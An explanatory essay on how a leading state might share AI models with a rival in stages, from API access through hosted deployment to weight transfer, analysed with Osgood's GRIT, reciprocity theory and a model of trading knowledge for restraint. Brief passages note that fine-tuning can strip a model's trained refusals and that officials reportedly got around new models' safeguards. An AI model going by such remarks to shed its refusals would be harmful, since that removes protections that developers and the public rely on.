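# Sharing AI with a rival state in stages: from API access to hosted deployment to model weights

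## Three ways to share an AI model, and what a staged offer would contain

In staged sharing of artificial intelligence (AI), the state with the more capable AI (the leader) would give a competing state (the rival) access to its models in three steps. At the first step, the rival uses a model over the internet. At the second, a copy of the model runs on servers in the rival's territory or in a third country. At the third, the rival receives the model itself. The leader moves to the next step only if the rival has behaved well at the current one. This follows the pattern of small, reciprocated concessions that the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed during the Cold War. The most important case today is the United States as leader and China as rival.

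Giving a rival access to an AI model might encourage restraint, or at least provide some evidence of how the rival behaves, before the leader shares anything it cannot take back. Access might also strengthen the rival as a competitor. The likely size of both effects depends on what the leader shares.

### What a model consists of

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants consist mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using vast quantities of text and other data, and the finished weights determine what the model can do. Some Chinese models now have more than two trillion weights, as Chan reported in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026). At one byte per weight, that makes a file of about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file takes hours, whereas producing it requires a large cluster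 of specialised chips and can take months.

Running a trained model is called inference. Chips apply the model's weights to a request and produce an answer. Every answer takes chip time, so a state with the weights but few chips has a capable model that it can run only slowly or in few copies.

Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that changes the weights for some purpose, such as making a general model better at contract law. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but these refusals are stored in the weights, so anyone who can fine-tune the model can undo them. Developers also use filters outside the weights to inspect what goes into the model and what comes out, and whoever runs the servers controls those filters.

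### Four questions about each form

The three forms of sharing differ in who holds the weights, who sees the requests, who can switch the model off and who can alter it. Versions of the middle form, hosted deployment, differ enough to need separate rows.

| Form of sharing | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can switch it off | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The leader's company | The company | The company, or its government by order | The company |
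| Hosted deployment: the leader's company runs a site in the rival's territory | The company, on machines within the rival's reach | The company, and the rival's authorities if local law gives them the records | The company, or the rival by closing the site | The company |
| Hosted deployment: a third country hosts the site | The company, on machines within the host's reach | The company, and the host if contract or local law allows | The company or the host government | The company |
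| Hosted deployment: the rival owns the building, the leader keeps the keys | The rival has the encrypted file, the leader the means of reading it | The rival, and the leader if its software reports back | The leader by withholding the keys, the rival by cutting the power | The leader, and the rival within limits the software sets |
| Weight transfer | The rival | The rival | The rival alone | The rival |

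An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to servers that the model's owner controls. API access is the most comfortable form of sharing for the leader. It is somewhat awkward for the rival, because its engineers and officials give a foreign company a running record of what they are working on.

A company can cut off API access to its models, and its government can order it to do so. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the American AI company Anthropic to deny two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic suspended access on 12 June, three days after releasing the models. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, Chow wrote in *US blocks foreign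 access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June after a review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The order applied equally to allies and rivals. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, says it revealed a "kill switch" and expects other countries to be slower to give up Chinese models because of it. The power to cut off access, which reassures the leader, therefore gives every other country a reason to value API access less.

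Switching off access does not take back everything, because a customer may already have collected the model's answers in bulk and trained its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. American officials accuse Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and Beijing dismisses the charge, as Chan reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (2026).

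Hosted deployment is a compromise between API access and handing over the weights, and it can take three forms. If the leader's company runs a site inside the rival's territory with its own staff, the rival may gain a legal hold over the records, and the weights are within reach of its police. Hosting in a third country keeps the machines out of the rival's hands, but the host government can also close the site, and both sides' intelligence services will want to get inside. In the third form, the rival owns the building and the machines, while the leader keeps the cryptographic keys needed to read the stored weights. The rival's requests can then stay within its own territory, which is probably what a security-minded government would want most. But if the rival can break the protection at its leisure, the leader will have unintentionally handed over the weights.

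Once a state has a model's weights, it can copy them, run the model as widely as its chips allow, and fine-tune it for purposes the giver never learns of. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download them and do the same.

The Chinese government has proposed much the same distinctions for its own exports. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by Xie and Huang (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, a commerce ministry spokesperson said an export occurs when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Serving a restricted model through an API, an app or a website would not count as an export. Installing the model abroad would count, but a company could get a licence automatically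 if it installed the model on its own overseas cloud, where the ministry thinks the risk is easier to control.

So far the draft follows the order of the staged sequence, but it departs from that order at the last step. Open-source release would also qualify for automatic licensing, and technology already in the public domain would not be controlled at all. A ranking based only on how hard transfers are to reverse would put open release at the top. Governments deciding what to share have commercial aims as well as security ones, and the ministry says its reason here is to support an open-source ecosystem.

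### Adjustments within a step

The leading state can adjust many smaller settings between one form of sharing and the next. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the US government might use AI's benefits as a bargaining tool, lists most of them.

The model's age is the simplest term to set. The essay suggests offering models one to three generations behind the leader's best. A lag in months is easier to reason about because it can be compared with the capability gap, the number of months by which the rival's best model trails the leader's. Suppose the gap is eight months. A model twelve months old is then worse than what the rival already has, and worth little except perhaps as a cheap alternative. A model four months old puts the rival about four months ahead of its own work. This arithmetic is rough, since a rival may be level in one field and far behind in another, but it shows that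 an offer can be safe because the model is too old to be of value to the rival. Access to one fixed model also loses its value as a reward, because the rival will catch up with it in another few months. Rolling access, to whatever model is a fixed number of months old, keeps its value for as long as the gap stays open.

A leader can also share a narrow model, built for one job such as medical diagnosis or managing supply chains, instead of a general one. Narrow models are easier to evaluate, and for competitors the essay suggests models that help defence more than attack. These are harder to find than they may seem, because a model that detects software flaws, for example, helps both people who want to patch them and people who want to exploit them. The Chinese draft puts AI-assisted vulnerability discovery on its restricted list.

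Monitoring can range from real-time inspection of requests to periodic audits to almost nothing. The leader can separately limit the model's speed and how many copies run in parallel. Ten thousand copies working around the clock are closer to a research institute than to a single consultant, so a cap on copies limits how far access could speed up the rival's own AI development. The leader can also restrict outputs, by fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers, and can decide how much to disclose about how it built the model.

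Most of these settings work only while the leader runs the servers. Under API access, the leader can tighten or loosen any of them at any time. In a hosted deployment, it can adjust those that its software still enforces on the site. After a weight transfer, only the choices it made beforehand still apply: how old a model to give, how narrow, and with what refusals trained in. The recipient can then remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

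A staged offer would therefore have to name, for each step, the model and its age, the form of access, the settings, the conduct that opens the next step and the conduct that returns both sides to an earlier one. The first step might be API access to a narrow model somewhat better than the rival's own, with full monitoring and a low cap on copies. The side sharing the model could then loosen the terms several times before any server crossed a border, so the offer could have more than three steps. However, no setting can make the handover of weights gradual.

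### Who has proposed what, and for whom

Most writing on the subject concerns sharing with poorer countries or with friendly ones. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), distinguishes three kinds of benefit sharing. A state or company can share the resources used to make AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It can share access to finished systems through applications, APIs or openly available weights. Or it can share the financial proceeds, for example through cash transfers or a global development fund. Staged sharing belongs to the second kind, though the report does not list hosted deployment as a way to give access. The intended recipients are mainly low- and middle-income countries and potential partners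 in AI governance. The report lists easing the pressure to race among the possible geopolitical motives, but the United States and China appear chiefly as givers competing for other countries' goodwill.

The most concrete plan for moving a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, across borders comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The paper explores four institutions: national regulation of the largest training runs, an international inspection agency, an agreement controlling advanced chips, and a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. Belfield gives two options for access to a model trained by the joint project. Users in all the participating countries could reach it through a central API. Alternatively, the project could securely transfer the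 weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would fine-tune the model for local uses and sell API access at home.

Belfield compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to nuclear power stations under inspection. Monitors would watch the licensed entities to stop them from passing on copies of the model or fine-tuning it into something dangerous. This option is an in-between case on the four questions, because the recipient holds and alters the weights under supervision. The recipient would have to tolerate that supervision.

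This plan is also staged. The partners begin with a pilot, raise their investment with each new generation of chips if the pilot goes well, and gradually widen access as they build trust. Belfield names countries such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Canada as partners. Belfield thinks adversaries are unlikely to be invited, since including one "would pose an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft". An adversary would instead get information, perhaps advance notice of training runs or redacted results of safety tests, and possibly inspections.

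*Sharing the AI Windfall* comes closer to describing an offer to a rival. It suggests that the United States give competitor states narrow defensive models in return for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk AI development and not to steal the weights of American models. It recommends "phased implementation with reversible steps", especially where mutual distrust is deep. For example, China might halt a frontier programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart the programme if the United States broke the deal.

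The essay also distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Unmonitored access to the best American models counts as power-sharing. The essay leaves this open as an option for the hardest bargains, such as persuading China to give up developing extremely advanced AI, but doesn't work out how it would be done. A transfer of weights cannot be one of the essay's reversible steps.

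No published proposal, then, appears to contain the full three-step sequence for a rival. The literature does include narrow models for a competitor and reversible phases. It also includes central API access to a frontier model and a supervised transfer of its weights, but as offers to allies. There is no worked-out proposal for hosted deployment as a middle step for a rival, although much would depend on it because it is the last point at which the leader could still reverse its decision.

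### What American and Chinese users can reach now

According to MacCarthy, as of July 2026 the Chinese government had approved no American frontier models for use in China, and American companies barred Chinese users. Chinese researchers and company engineers use the models anyway through overseas proxies, and for a long time the authorities let them.

That tolerance is declining. On 8 July a Chinese regulator warned of a "security backdoor" in versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as CBS News reported in *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. The alleged flaw could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent, according to ChinaTechNews.com's article of the same title (2026). The regulator advised organisations to uninstall the tool or upgrade to a version without the code in question. The technology company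 Alibaba had already told its staff it would ban the tool. Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use Claude Code, as Chow reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (2026). The regulator's warning and Anthropic's reply can both be true, and the advice to upgrade makes sense only if many Chinese organisations were using the tool anyway.

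In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, went further and named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a risk to Chinese infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*).

An official offer of API access would therefore need permission from both the American side and Beijing, and neither permission now exists. The offer would also be worth less than it looks to a rival whose engineers already get access unofficially, though it could add reliability, legal cover and perhaps a better model.

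Models move much more freely from China to the United States. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and American firms have built on them. MacCarthy notes that Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and one analyst estimates that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a choice of models. These releases are in effect unconditional transfers of weights from the trailing state to the leading one.

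A Department of Homeland Security order from late July, made public in October, requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products built with them, and to stop buying them. Chan reported that the reasons in the notice include that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. This objection is sound for DeepSeek's API but much weaker for a downloaded copy running on American machines, which doesn't need to send requests to China. Outside the government, those copies remain widely available and mostly free.

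Beijing may yet restrict the supply of Chinese models abroad. According to Chan, the October draft could restrict the export of models (in practice, their weights) with two trillion or more parameters, a size that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both exceed. Public consultation ran until 15 November. In the meantime, the commerce ministry's notice announcing the draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register before they sell a listed technology abroad or license it for foreign use. In July, Chinese officials also discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

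## The case for small steps that invite a response

The argument for starting small rests on Osgood's account of what kept the Cold War going. In a talk to Tocsin, a student peace group at Harvard, he said that every move brought "a corresponding military reaction and a psychological mirror image", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). When one government builds missiles to protect itself, its rival takes them for a threat and builds its own, which convinces the first government that it was right to worry. Disarmament talks seemed futile to Osgood in that atmosphere.

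Osgood hoped that because each side answered hostile moves so promptly, it might answer friendly ones too. His evidence was slight but recent. Early in 1961 the Soviet Union released airmen from an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, and President Kennedy repeated that U-2 spy flights were over. Afterwards Osgood saw a marked change in how each country's press portrayed the other.

A similar spiral could develop over AI. The leader restricts the rival's access to chips and models as a precaution. The rival sees this as an attempt to hold it back and invests heavily in its own industry. The leader then treats that investment as a bid for dominance.

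Not everyone accepted the diagnosis. Time's *Throwing the Book* (1962), an article on a collection of essays that included one by Osgood, complained of a "strange liberal assumption" that American hostility had caused the Cold War. If Soviet and Chinese hostility had caused it, concessions would only encourage an aggressor. But a government can try Osgood's approach without settling the question first. Proof of good intentions may never come, but the government can learn something about whether the other side is frightened or predatory by taking a step too small to do much damage.

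### Osgood's rules

Osgood set out his strategy in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He described it as an arms race in reverse and called it GRIT, for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction. The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of his rules.

One side acts without waiting for an agreement. It publicly announces each step beforehand, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to reciprocate in some form. The opponent should not be able to predict what the step will be, or where and when it will happen, before the announcement. The steps should cover science, culture, trade and law as well as weapons, and take place in different parts of the world. They must also be sincere, because Osgood expected allies and enemies alike to see through a pretence. The initiator has to keep going "over a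 considerable time period", even if the opponent doesn't respond at first or a crisis breaks out somewhere else. It takes bigger risks only in proportion to how much the opponent reciprocates.

Osgood also wanted each step to be one that the opponent could check and that would not endanger the initiator. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), explains that each step should be small and reversible enough to keep the country safe, yet "large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary" that something has changed. These requirements conflict because a gesture that gives up nothing is safe but will probably convince nobody.

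The rule about persistence, the easiest to mock, tells a government to keep making friendly gestures to an enemy that has ignored them. Osgood reasoned that a distrustful government will dismiss a single friendly act as a trick, but that a long series is harder to explain away, particularly if the initiator said in advance what it would do and then did it. He told Tocsin that people misunderstand words until deeds clarify them.

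In 1980 Osgood published a longer list of ten criteria. According to Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, these put much more weight on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. The later list is probably the better guide for AI, because one mistaken step could give the rival something that can't be taken back.

### GRIT, tit-for-tat and treaties

*Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway 1998) compares GRIT with tit-for-tat and conditional reciprocity. In its example, the United States has nuclear warheads on missiles that it will dismantle once a pending treaty takes effect. Under GRIT, it announces that it has removed 50 warheads and plans to remove more, leaves the work visible to Russian satellites, and invites Russia to take similar steps. Under tit-for-tat, it removes 50 and tells the press, but doesn't promise to remove more or openly invite Russia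 to respond. It removes more only if Russia does something equivalent. Under conditional reciprocity, it offers to remove 100 warheads if Russia removes 100 of its own.

| | GRIT | Tit-for-tat | Conditional reciprocity | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | One side acts and invites a response | One side acts and waits | One side makes an offer with a condition | Both sides negotiate |
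| More steps without a response? | Yes, for a time | No | No | No |
| Who chooses the response | The responder | The responder | The initiator | Both, in the text |
| What binds the two sides | Expectation | Expectation | Expectation, or an informal understanding | Law |

A treaty spells out what each side must do and usually provides for verification, but it is slow, and in the United States it needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Osgood called GRIT "more like courtship than marriage", and Bunn and Holloway note that informal steps have sometimes contributed to a later treaty. They also point out that in most cases where reciprocity worked, the two sides had talked before either acted, so diplomats can discuss a unilateral step before it is taken.

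Tit-for-tat has the stronger record. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player always gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won in a field of 15 strategies and again in a field of 63. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, report that a more forgiving version, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament had anyone entered it but finished 24th in the second. How well forgiveness works depends on the opponent, and the same caution applies to GRIT, whose early steps are more forgiving than tit-for-tat. Psychologists, including Lindskold and Collins (1978) in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had already tested both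 GRIT and tit-for-tat in the laboratory.

There is also a case against strict reciprocity. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a formal model in which a state has to choose, to some extent, between immediate cooperation and long-term trust. If every good act earns a prompt reward, even a hostile state has reason to behave well, so its good behaviour reveals little about its intentions. A friendly response to an unconditional initiative is somewhat better evidence. GRIT keeps this advantage only at the start, because its later, larger steps depend on the response.

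A staged offer of AI that names the conduct required for each new step is mostly conditional reciprocity, although it draws on Osgood. Osgood's GRIT fits better within a step. The leader could start with API access to a modest model and raise the cap on copies once or twice, even if the rival does nothing in return. It could then require specific conduct before putting any server abroad. That requirement gives up some of the patience Osgood valued, but patience is much less risky while the leader can still switch the model off.

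### How the rules fit AI models

A government can close a foreign base, one of Osgood's examples, without asking its opponent. It can also offer API access unilaterally, but no sharing takes place unless a customer accepts the offer and, in China, Beijing approves.

The leader can easily announce one step in advance, but announcing the whole sequence breaks the rule of unpredictability, because a rival that knows weights come last can behave well until it gets them. The leader could keep some surprise by announcing only the general policy and the next step, though the rival would then have less incentive to cooperate because it couldn't see the later rewards.

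The rival can easily confirm that it has access by using the model. It would find it harder to confirm that the model is the one promised, runs at full strength, and sends no extra data back to the provider. The Chinese regulator's warning about a backdoor in Claude Code suggests that such doubts would surface quickly.

The sequence also lacks variety, because API access, hosted deployment and weights all deliver the same product. Osgood would have mixed in other gestures, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* contains several candidates. The United States could let other states add their own tests to those that American models undergo before release. It could invite foreign scientists to join technical safety work, or give selected governments regular updates on American AI development. It could also make a verifiable commitment not to build systems with certain offensive capabilities. Most of these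 would strengthen a rival far less than access to a frontier model would.

Osgood's approach fits AI sharing worst on security. In most of his steps, the initiator stopped doing something or gave something up. If the other side took advantage, the initiator could start again and be more or less where it had been. Sharing a model strengthens the rival, which keeps whatever it builds or learns with the model even after the leader cuts off access. The gesture is also harder to interpret. Abandoning a base near a rival's border is fairly good evidence that a state doesn't plan to attack from it. An offer of API access might be generous, but it might equally be an attempt to make the rival dependent or to read its engineers' requests.

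One of Osgood's own examples comes closer to sharing. He suggested making America's early warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first. This would have given the Soviet Union something useful, but only while it feared an attack. The nearest AI equivalent would be a narrow model that helps the rival protect its hospitals or power stations and is of little use for anything else. Such models are scarce, but one would be better to share first than a general model of the same age.

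At the API step, the leader can continue without a response from the rival and without losing much, provided it controls the model's age and the cap on copies. To persist, it has to renew the offer with newer models, and each renewal is a new initiative that it can announce or withhold.

Enlarging the steps in proportion to the response works well for speed limits and copy caps, which the leader can adjust by small amounts. It works badly for weights because it is hard to say how many safety reports or hours of inspection would be proportionate to a permanent copy of a frontier model. Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler's related criticism that GRIT has no mechanism to ensure good behaviour once the stakes and the temptation to cheat have grown.

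### What a rival could give back

Osgood let the responder choose how to respond. The rival in this case has weaker AI to offer, so its most useful contributions may be information and access. (It could also hold back from dangerous development, but then the leader is closer to buying restraint than to inviting a gesture.)

Incident reports would be the easiest response for the rival to give. It could tell the leader when one of its models behaved dangerously in testing, or when criminals used one in a new way. The leader might learn early of a problem that its own models share. But it could not easily tell what the rival left out, so a long run of reports is only modest evidence that the rival is being candid.

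Safety test results are easier to check, at least for models with published weights. If a Chinese company reports that its open model refuses to help with biological weapons, an American laboratory can download the model and rerun the test. For unreleased models, the states might examine each other's systems. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests such peer evaluations as a way for states to oversee each other's commitments, ideally with methods that protect secrets.

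The leader would learn the most from inspecting the rival's data centres or training runs. Allowing this would also be the rival's largest concession, because it would let foreigners near its most valuable industrial secrets, some of which may be military as well. The rival seems unlikely to agree to inspection in return for a few months of API access, but inspection is more plausible as a condition of hosted deployment.

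The rival could also share its own models. American users already have the weights of many Chinese models, so Beijing would have to offer something new, such as access to unreleased systems. These might do little for American productivity if they trail the best American models, but they would let the United States measure the capability gap directly, and it needs that measurement to decide how old a model it can safely share. Beijing could also promise that open releases will continue. That promise would have meant little before Beijing drafted export rules covering its largest models, but it might now count as a concession.

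None of these returns can easily be valued against API access, which could cause political trouble at home. Quek and Yeung (2026), in *Deescalating a Trade War*, ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China about cutting tariffs. When the other country cut its tariffs first, 67 to 72 per cent of Americans and 77 to 84 per cent of Chinese wanted their own government to reciprocate, depending on whether it gave back less than it had received, the same or more. But approval fell sharply when their own country moved first and the other side returned less than it got. Tariff cuts can be compared in dollars, but voters and legislators would have to weigh access to a powerful model against a set of incident reports, and an opponent of the policy could easily call the exchange a swindle.

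### Proposals for the United States and China

*Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends small, reversible steps mainly to make promises believable. A state that distrusts the United States will not give up much for a benefit that Washington could later withhold. Phasing lets each side see the other keep its promises before committing more, and it lets both reverse course. The essay lists phasing alongside other tools, including outside inspectors, formal treaties and penalties agreed in advance, such as forfeiting assets that both sides have placed in escrow. It also advises the United States to start making and keeping promises about AI benefits in the next few years, to build a record for bigger negotiations later.

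This is closer to a bargain carried out in stages than to GRIT, since the two sides would agree on the stages. The essay also gives a reason to hurry. If other states believe that the leader will soon be able to break its promises with almost no consequences, they may refuse any deal, even one they would otherwise want. Small steps would therefore do the most good while the leader still has something to lose by cheating.

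*Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (Freeman, 2025) is closer to Osgood. Freeman proposes that Washington and Beijing each begin with unilateral actions that are politically easy at home and already match their stated policies. The United States could restate its commitment to a peaceful outcome over Taiwan and make its patrols more routine. China could show more willingness to use military hotlines. If the other side responds, these steps could lead to harder ones. Freeman says the stronger party typically goes first, which in AI would be the country in the lead.

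In *How to find a face-saving way out of the US-China trade war*, the political scientist Kai He (2025) observes that the US and Chinese governments both had reasons to negotiate but feared that a unilateral gesture would look like capitulation. Freeman's answer is to choose gestures that suit domestic priorities, so that a leader can defend them at home even if the other side doesn't reciprocate.

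Frontier AI is a poor candidate by that standard. Freeman rates talks on military AI as an easy step for China, but rates seeking an agreement on the subject as a hard one for the United States, because loosening American controls on AI exports would contradict years of policy and invite accusations of weakness. Sharing a frontier model would presumably draw stronger accusations of the same kind. API access may therefore be the smallest of the three steps technically but still far too large politically to start with. Statements, joint tests and exchanges of safety information would have to come before it. In a 2026 article for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, Peter Quaranto similarly recommends voluntary steps on military AI, taken alone or in pairs, for countries that won't yet sign a treaty.

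Freeman also acknowledges that Washington and Beijing lack conditions the Cold War superpowers had. Those powers had reached rough military parity, had been badly frightened by the Cuban missile crisis, and shared a worry about Mao's China. Freeman expects China's secrecy, its red lines over Taiwan, and President Trump's habit of changing course to get in the way. The United States ordered foreign users cut off from two Anthropic models in June 2026 and withdrew the order 18 days later, which won't have reassured Beijing that American policy is consistent.

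### A strategy in search of a theory

In 1965 the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, called the approach "a strategy in search of a theory". He sympathised with its aims and thought it was too early to abandon it. But he accused its supporters of relying on undefended assumptions: that the American and Soviet systems were growing more alike, that officials under stress would respond reasonably, and that altruism was as strong a motive as self-interest. He also doubted that workers in arms factories would welcome a policy that threatened their jobs. He advised negotiating modest bilateral agreements first, which might make unilateral initiatives possible later.

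The complaint about altruism seems mistaken, at least against Osgood's version. A selfish government can take a small, reversible step simply because it wants to escape an expensive and dangerous race. The two societies need only have some outcome they both want to avoid; they do not have to converge. Horowitz's point about domestic interests is harder to answer. Both countries have companies and agencies that profit from rivalry in AI, and a friendly message from abroad does not change their incentives.

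As for the missing theory, there was already a formal one available. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had modelled arms races in 1939. In the usual notation, if *x* is one side's level of arms and *y* the other's, then

dx/dt = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

The first side arms faster the more it fears the other's weapons (*ky*) and the greater its standing grievance against the other (*g*), and more slowly the more its own weapons cost it (*ax*). The second side has a matching equation with its own constants.

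If the costs outweigh the fears, the race settles at a stable level, and a single cut by one side has no lasting effect because both sides drift back to where they were. If the fears outweigh the costs but the two sides have some underlying goodwill toward each other (a negative *g*), there is a threshold above which both arm without limit and below which both disarm. A unilateral cut that crosses the threshold can reverse the race, but a small cut will rarely be enough. In this model, small steps can do lasting good mainly by reducing *g*, the grievance, which is close to what Osgood hoped to achieve by changing each side's image of the other.

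The same equations show how sharing AI differs from self-limitation. If *x* is the leader's AI capability and *y* is the rival's, self-limitation lowers *x* and may also lower the rival's grievance. Sharing a model may lower the grievance too, but it raises *y*, which gives the leader more to fear. Sharing therefore calms the race only if the gain in goodwill outweighs the added fear, which is more likely with an old or narrow model than with a new and general one.

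Later scholars added more theory. *The social psychology of arms control and reciprocation* treats an initiative as an exchange between a sender trying to manage impressions and a receiver trying to interpret them, and examines when the receiver will reciprocate. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman found that game theorists, psychologists and researchers who count events between states had all come to recommend much the same mixture of cooperative initiatives and reciprocal responses. Evidence was scarcer than theory. Crescenzi and colleagues report that Richardson's model, and others that imply reciprocity between states, have found little empirical support.

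## The case for trading access for restraint

Osgood hoped that a series of small steps would change how two rivals saw each other. Another argument for sharing doesn't require their views to change. Trust matters when a state could gain by breaking its word. If each side always benefits more from continuing a deal than from quitting, two governments can both keep to it even if they deeply distrust each other.

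In a deal of this kind, the leading state gives its rival access to useful AI for as long as the rival holds back from developing the most dangerous kind. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think that President Trump's preference for deals based on shared interests, with little regard for shared values, could help the United States and China agree on AI safety, but they do not suggest offering models in exchange. Stafford and Trager (2022) give the most careful treatment of trading technology for restraint in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from GovAI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not diverting material to weapons.

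### How the model works

Two states each have a stock of knowledge about AI, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. Time passes in periods, and each period has four stages:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. Chance determines whether the research produces a discovery, and whether it causes a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
3. If a discovery at the frontier turns out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic position of both states, the race ends. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be.
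4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to give the other.

A state that alone has a discovery gets its full value in every period. If both have it, they split the value equally. Sharing therefore moves half the value of a discovery from the leader to the rival. The first state to reach transformative AI collects a prize in every later period, while the other suffers a loss. One of the draft's worked examples uses these values:

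| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ν | Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a frontier discovery is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| λφ | Expected harm to each state, per period, from one state's research | 0.25 |
| α | Value of one discovery, per period | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's prize, per period | 1 |
| κ | Loser's loss, per period | 4 |
| δ | Weight of the next period relative to this one | 0.95 |

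Without a deal, the two states usually race, although a rival that falls far enough behind may give up. Under the deal, the rival does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader withholds a discovery or the rival starts researching, the deal ends and they race from then on. The deal doesn't require the leader to share anything when it reaches transformative AI.

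Both sides can benefit. The leader is sure to win the race and no longer suffers from accidents in the rival's laboratories. The rival gives up any chance of winning, but it gains knowledge about as fast as it could have expected to through its own research, without paying for it.

### Why the gap matters

In the model, a rival far behind accepts a deal, or drops out without one, when the everyday benefits of AI are small. When those benefits are larger, research is worthwhile for the rival however far behind it is, and the leader may be the one that refuses to cooperate.

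The leader is always tempted to keep its next discovery to itself, which in the example gains it 0.45 in every later period. Since each period counts 5 per cent less than the one before, the total gain is 0.45 / (1 − 0.95) = 9. But withholding the discovery starts a race, with more accidents and some chance of losing. Winning instead of losing is worth 5 per period, or 100 in total from the day the race ends. A leader with a close rival therefore has good reason to share, but one far ahead has less reason because it would almost certainly win the race.

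In the example, a rival one discovery behind prefers to race. When the gap is two discoveries, both sides cooperate, and when it is three or more, the leader stops sharing. *The IAEA Solution* finds more generally that when the rewards for technological dominance are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. The everyday benefits of AI must also fall within a middle range, and if they are too high, no gap will produce a deal.

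Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach, although they are usually taken as a reason to expect an all-out race. In the example, if the loser's loss falls from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap because it no longer has enough to lose.

The model measures a lead in discoveries, which nobody knows how to convert into months, so we cannot use it to judge whether America's present lead over China is the right size. It does suggest that if the leader compensates only rivals close enough to threaten it, a state further behind has a reason to catch up. *Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly warns that states expecting compensation for slowing down may speed up first to improve their bargaining position.

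### Why knowledge can work where cash fails

A single large payment from the leader won't keep the rival out of the race, because the rival can take the money and carry on with its research. Regular payments also have a weakness, though it is less obvious.

If the leader pays cash and shares nothing, its lead grows with every discovery. Eventually the rival is so far behind that it wouldn't race even without payment, so the leader stops paying. The rival expects this and plans to leave the deal before then, while it can still compete. The leader expects that too, and plans to stop paying even earlier. By this reasoning, each side keeps moving its exit earlier until neither agrees to the deal at all.

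Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the gap between leader and rival constant. The rival could resume racing with about the same chance of winning as before, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works and cash fails when everyday discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. When discoveries are slow, payments may last long enough for the rival to accept them, and in some cases only cash works. Cash also lets the gap grow, which makes an unexpected event less likely to restart the race.

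### Deals with poor monitoring

A rival could accept the leader's knowledge and continue its own research in secret. Stafford and Trager extended the model to a case where the leader cannot observe the rival's research at all. The rival can't openly use what it discovers, and an accident would reveal the secret research. The rival still gains from cheating in some cases, and a leader that expects cheating won't offer a deal. But if transformative AI is distant, or accidents are common or damaging, secret research isn't worth the expense, and the deal holds without any monitoring of the rival.

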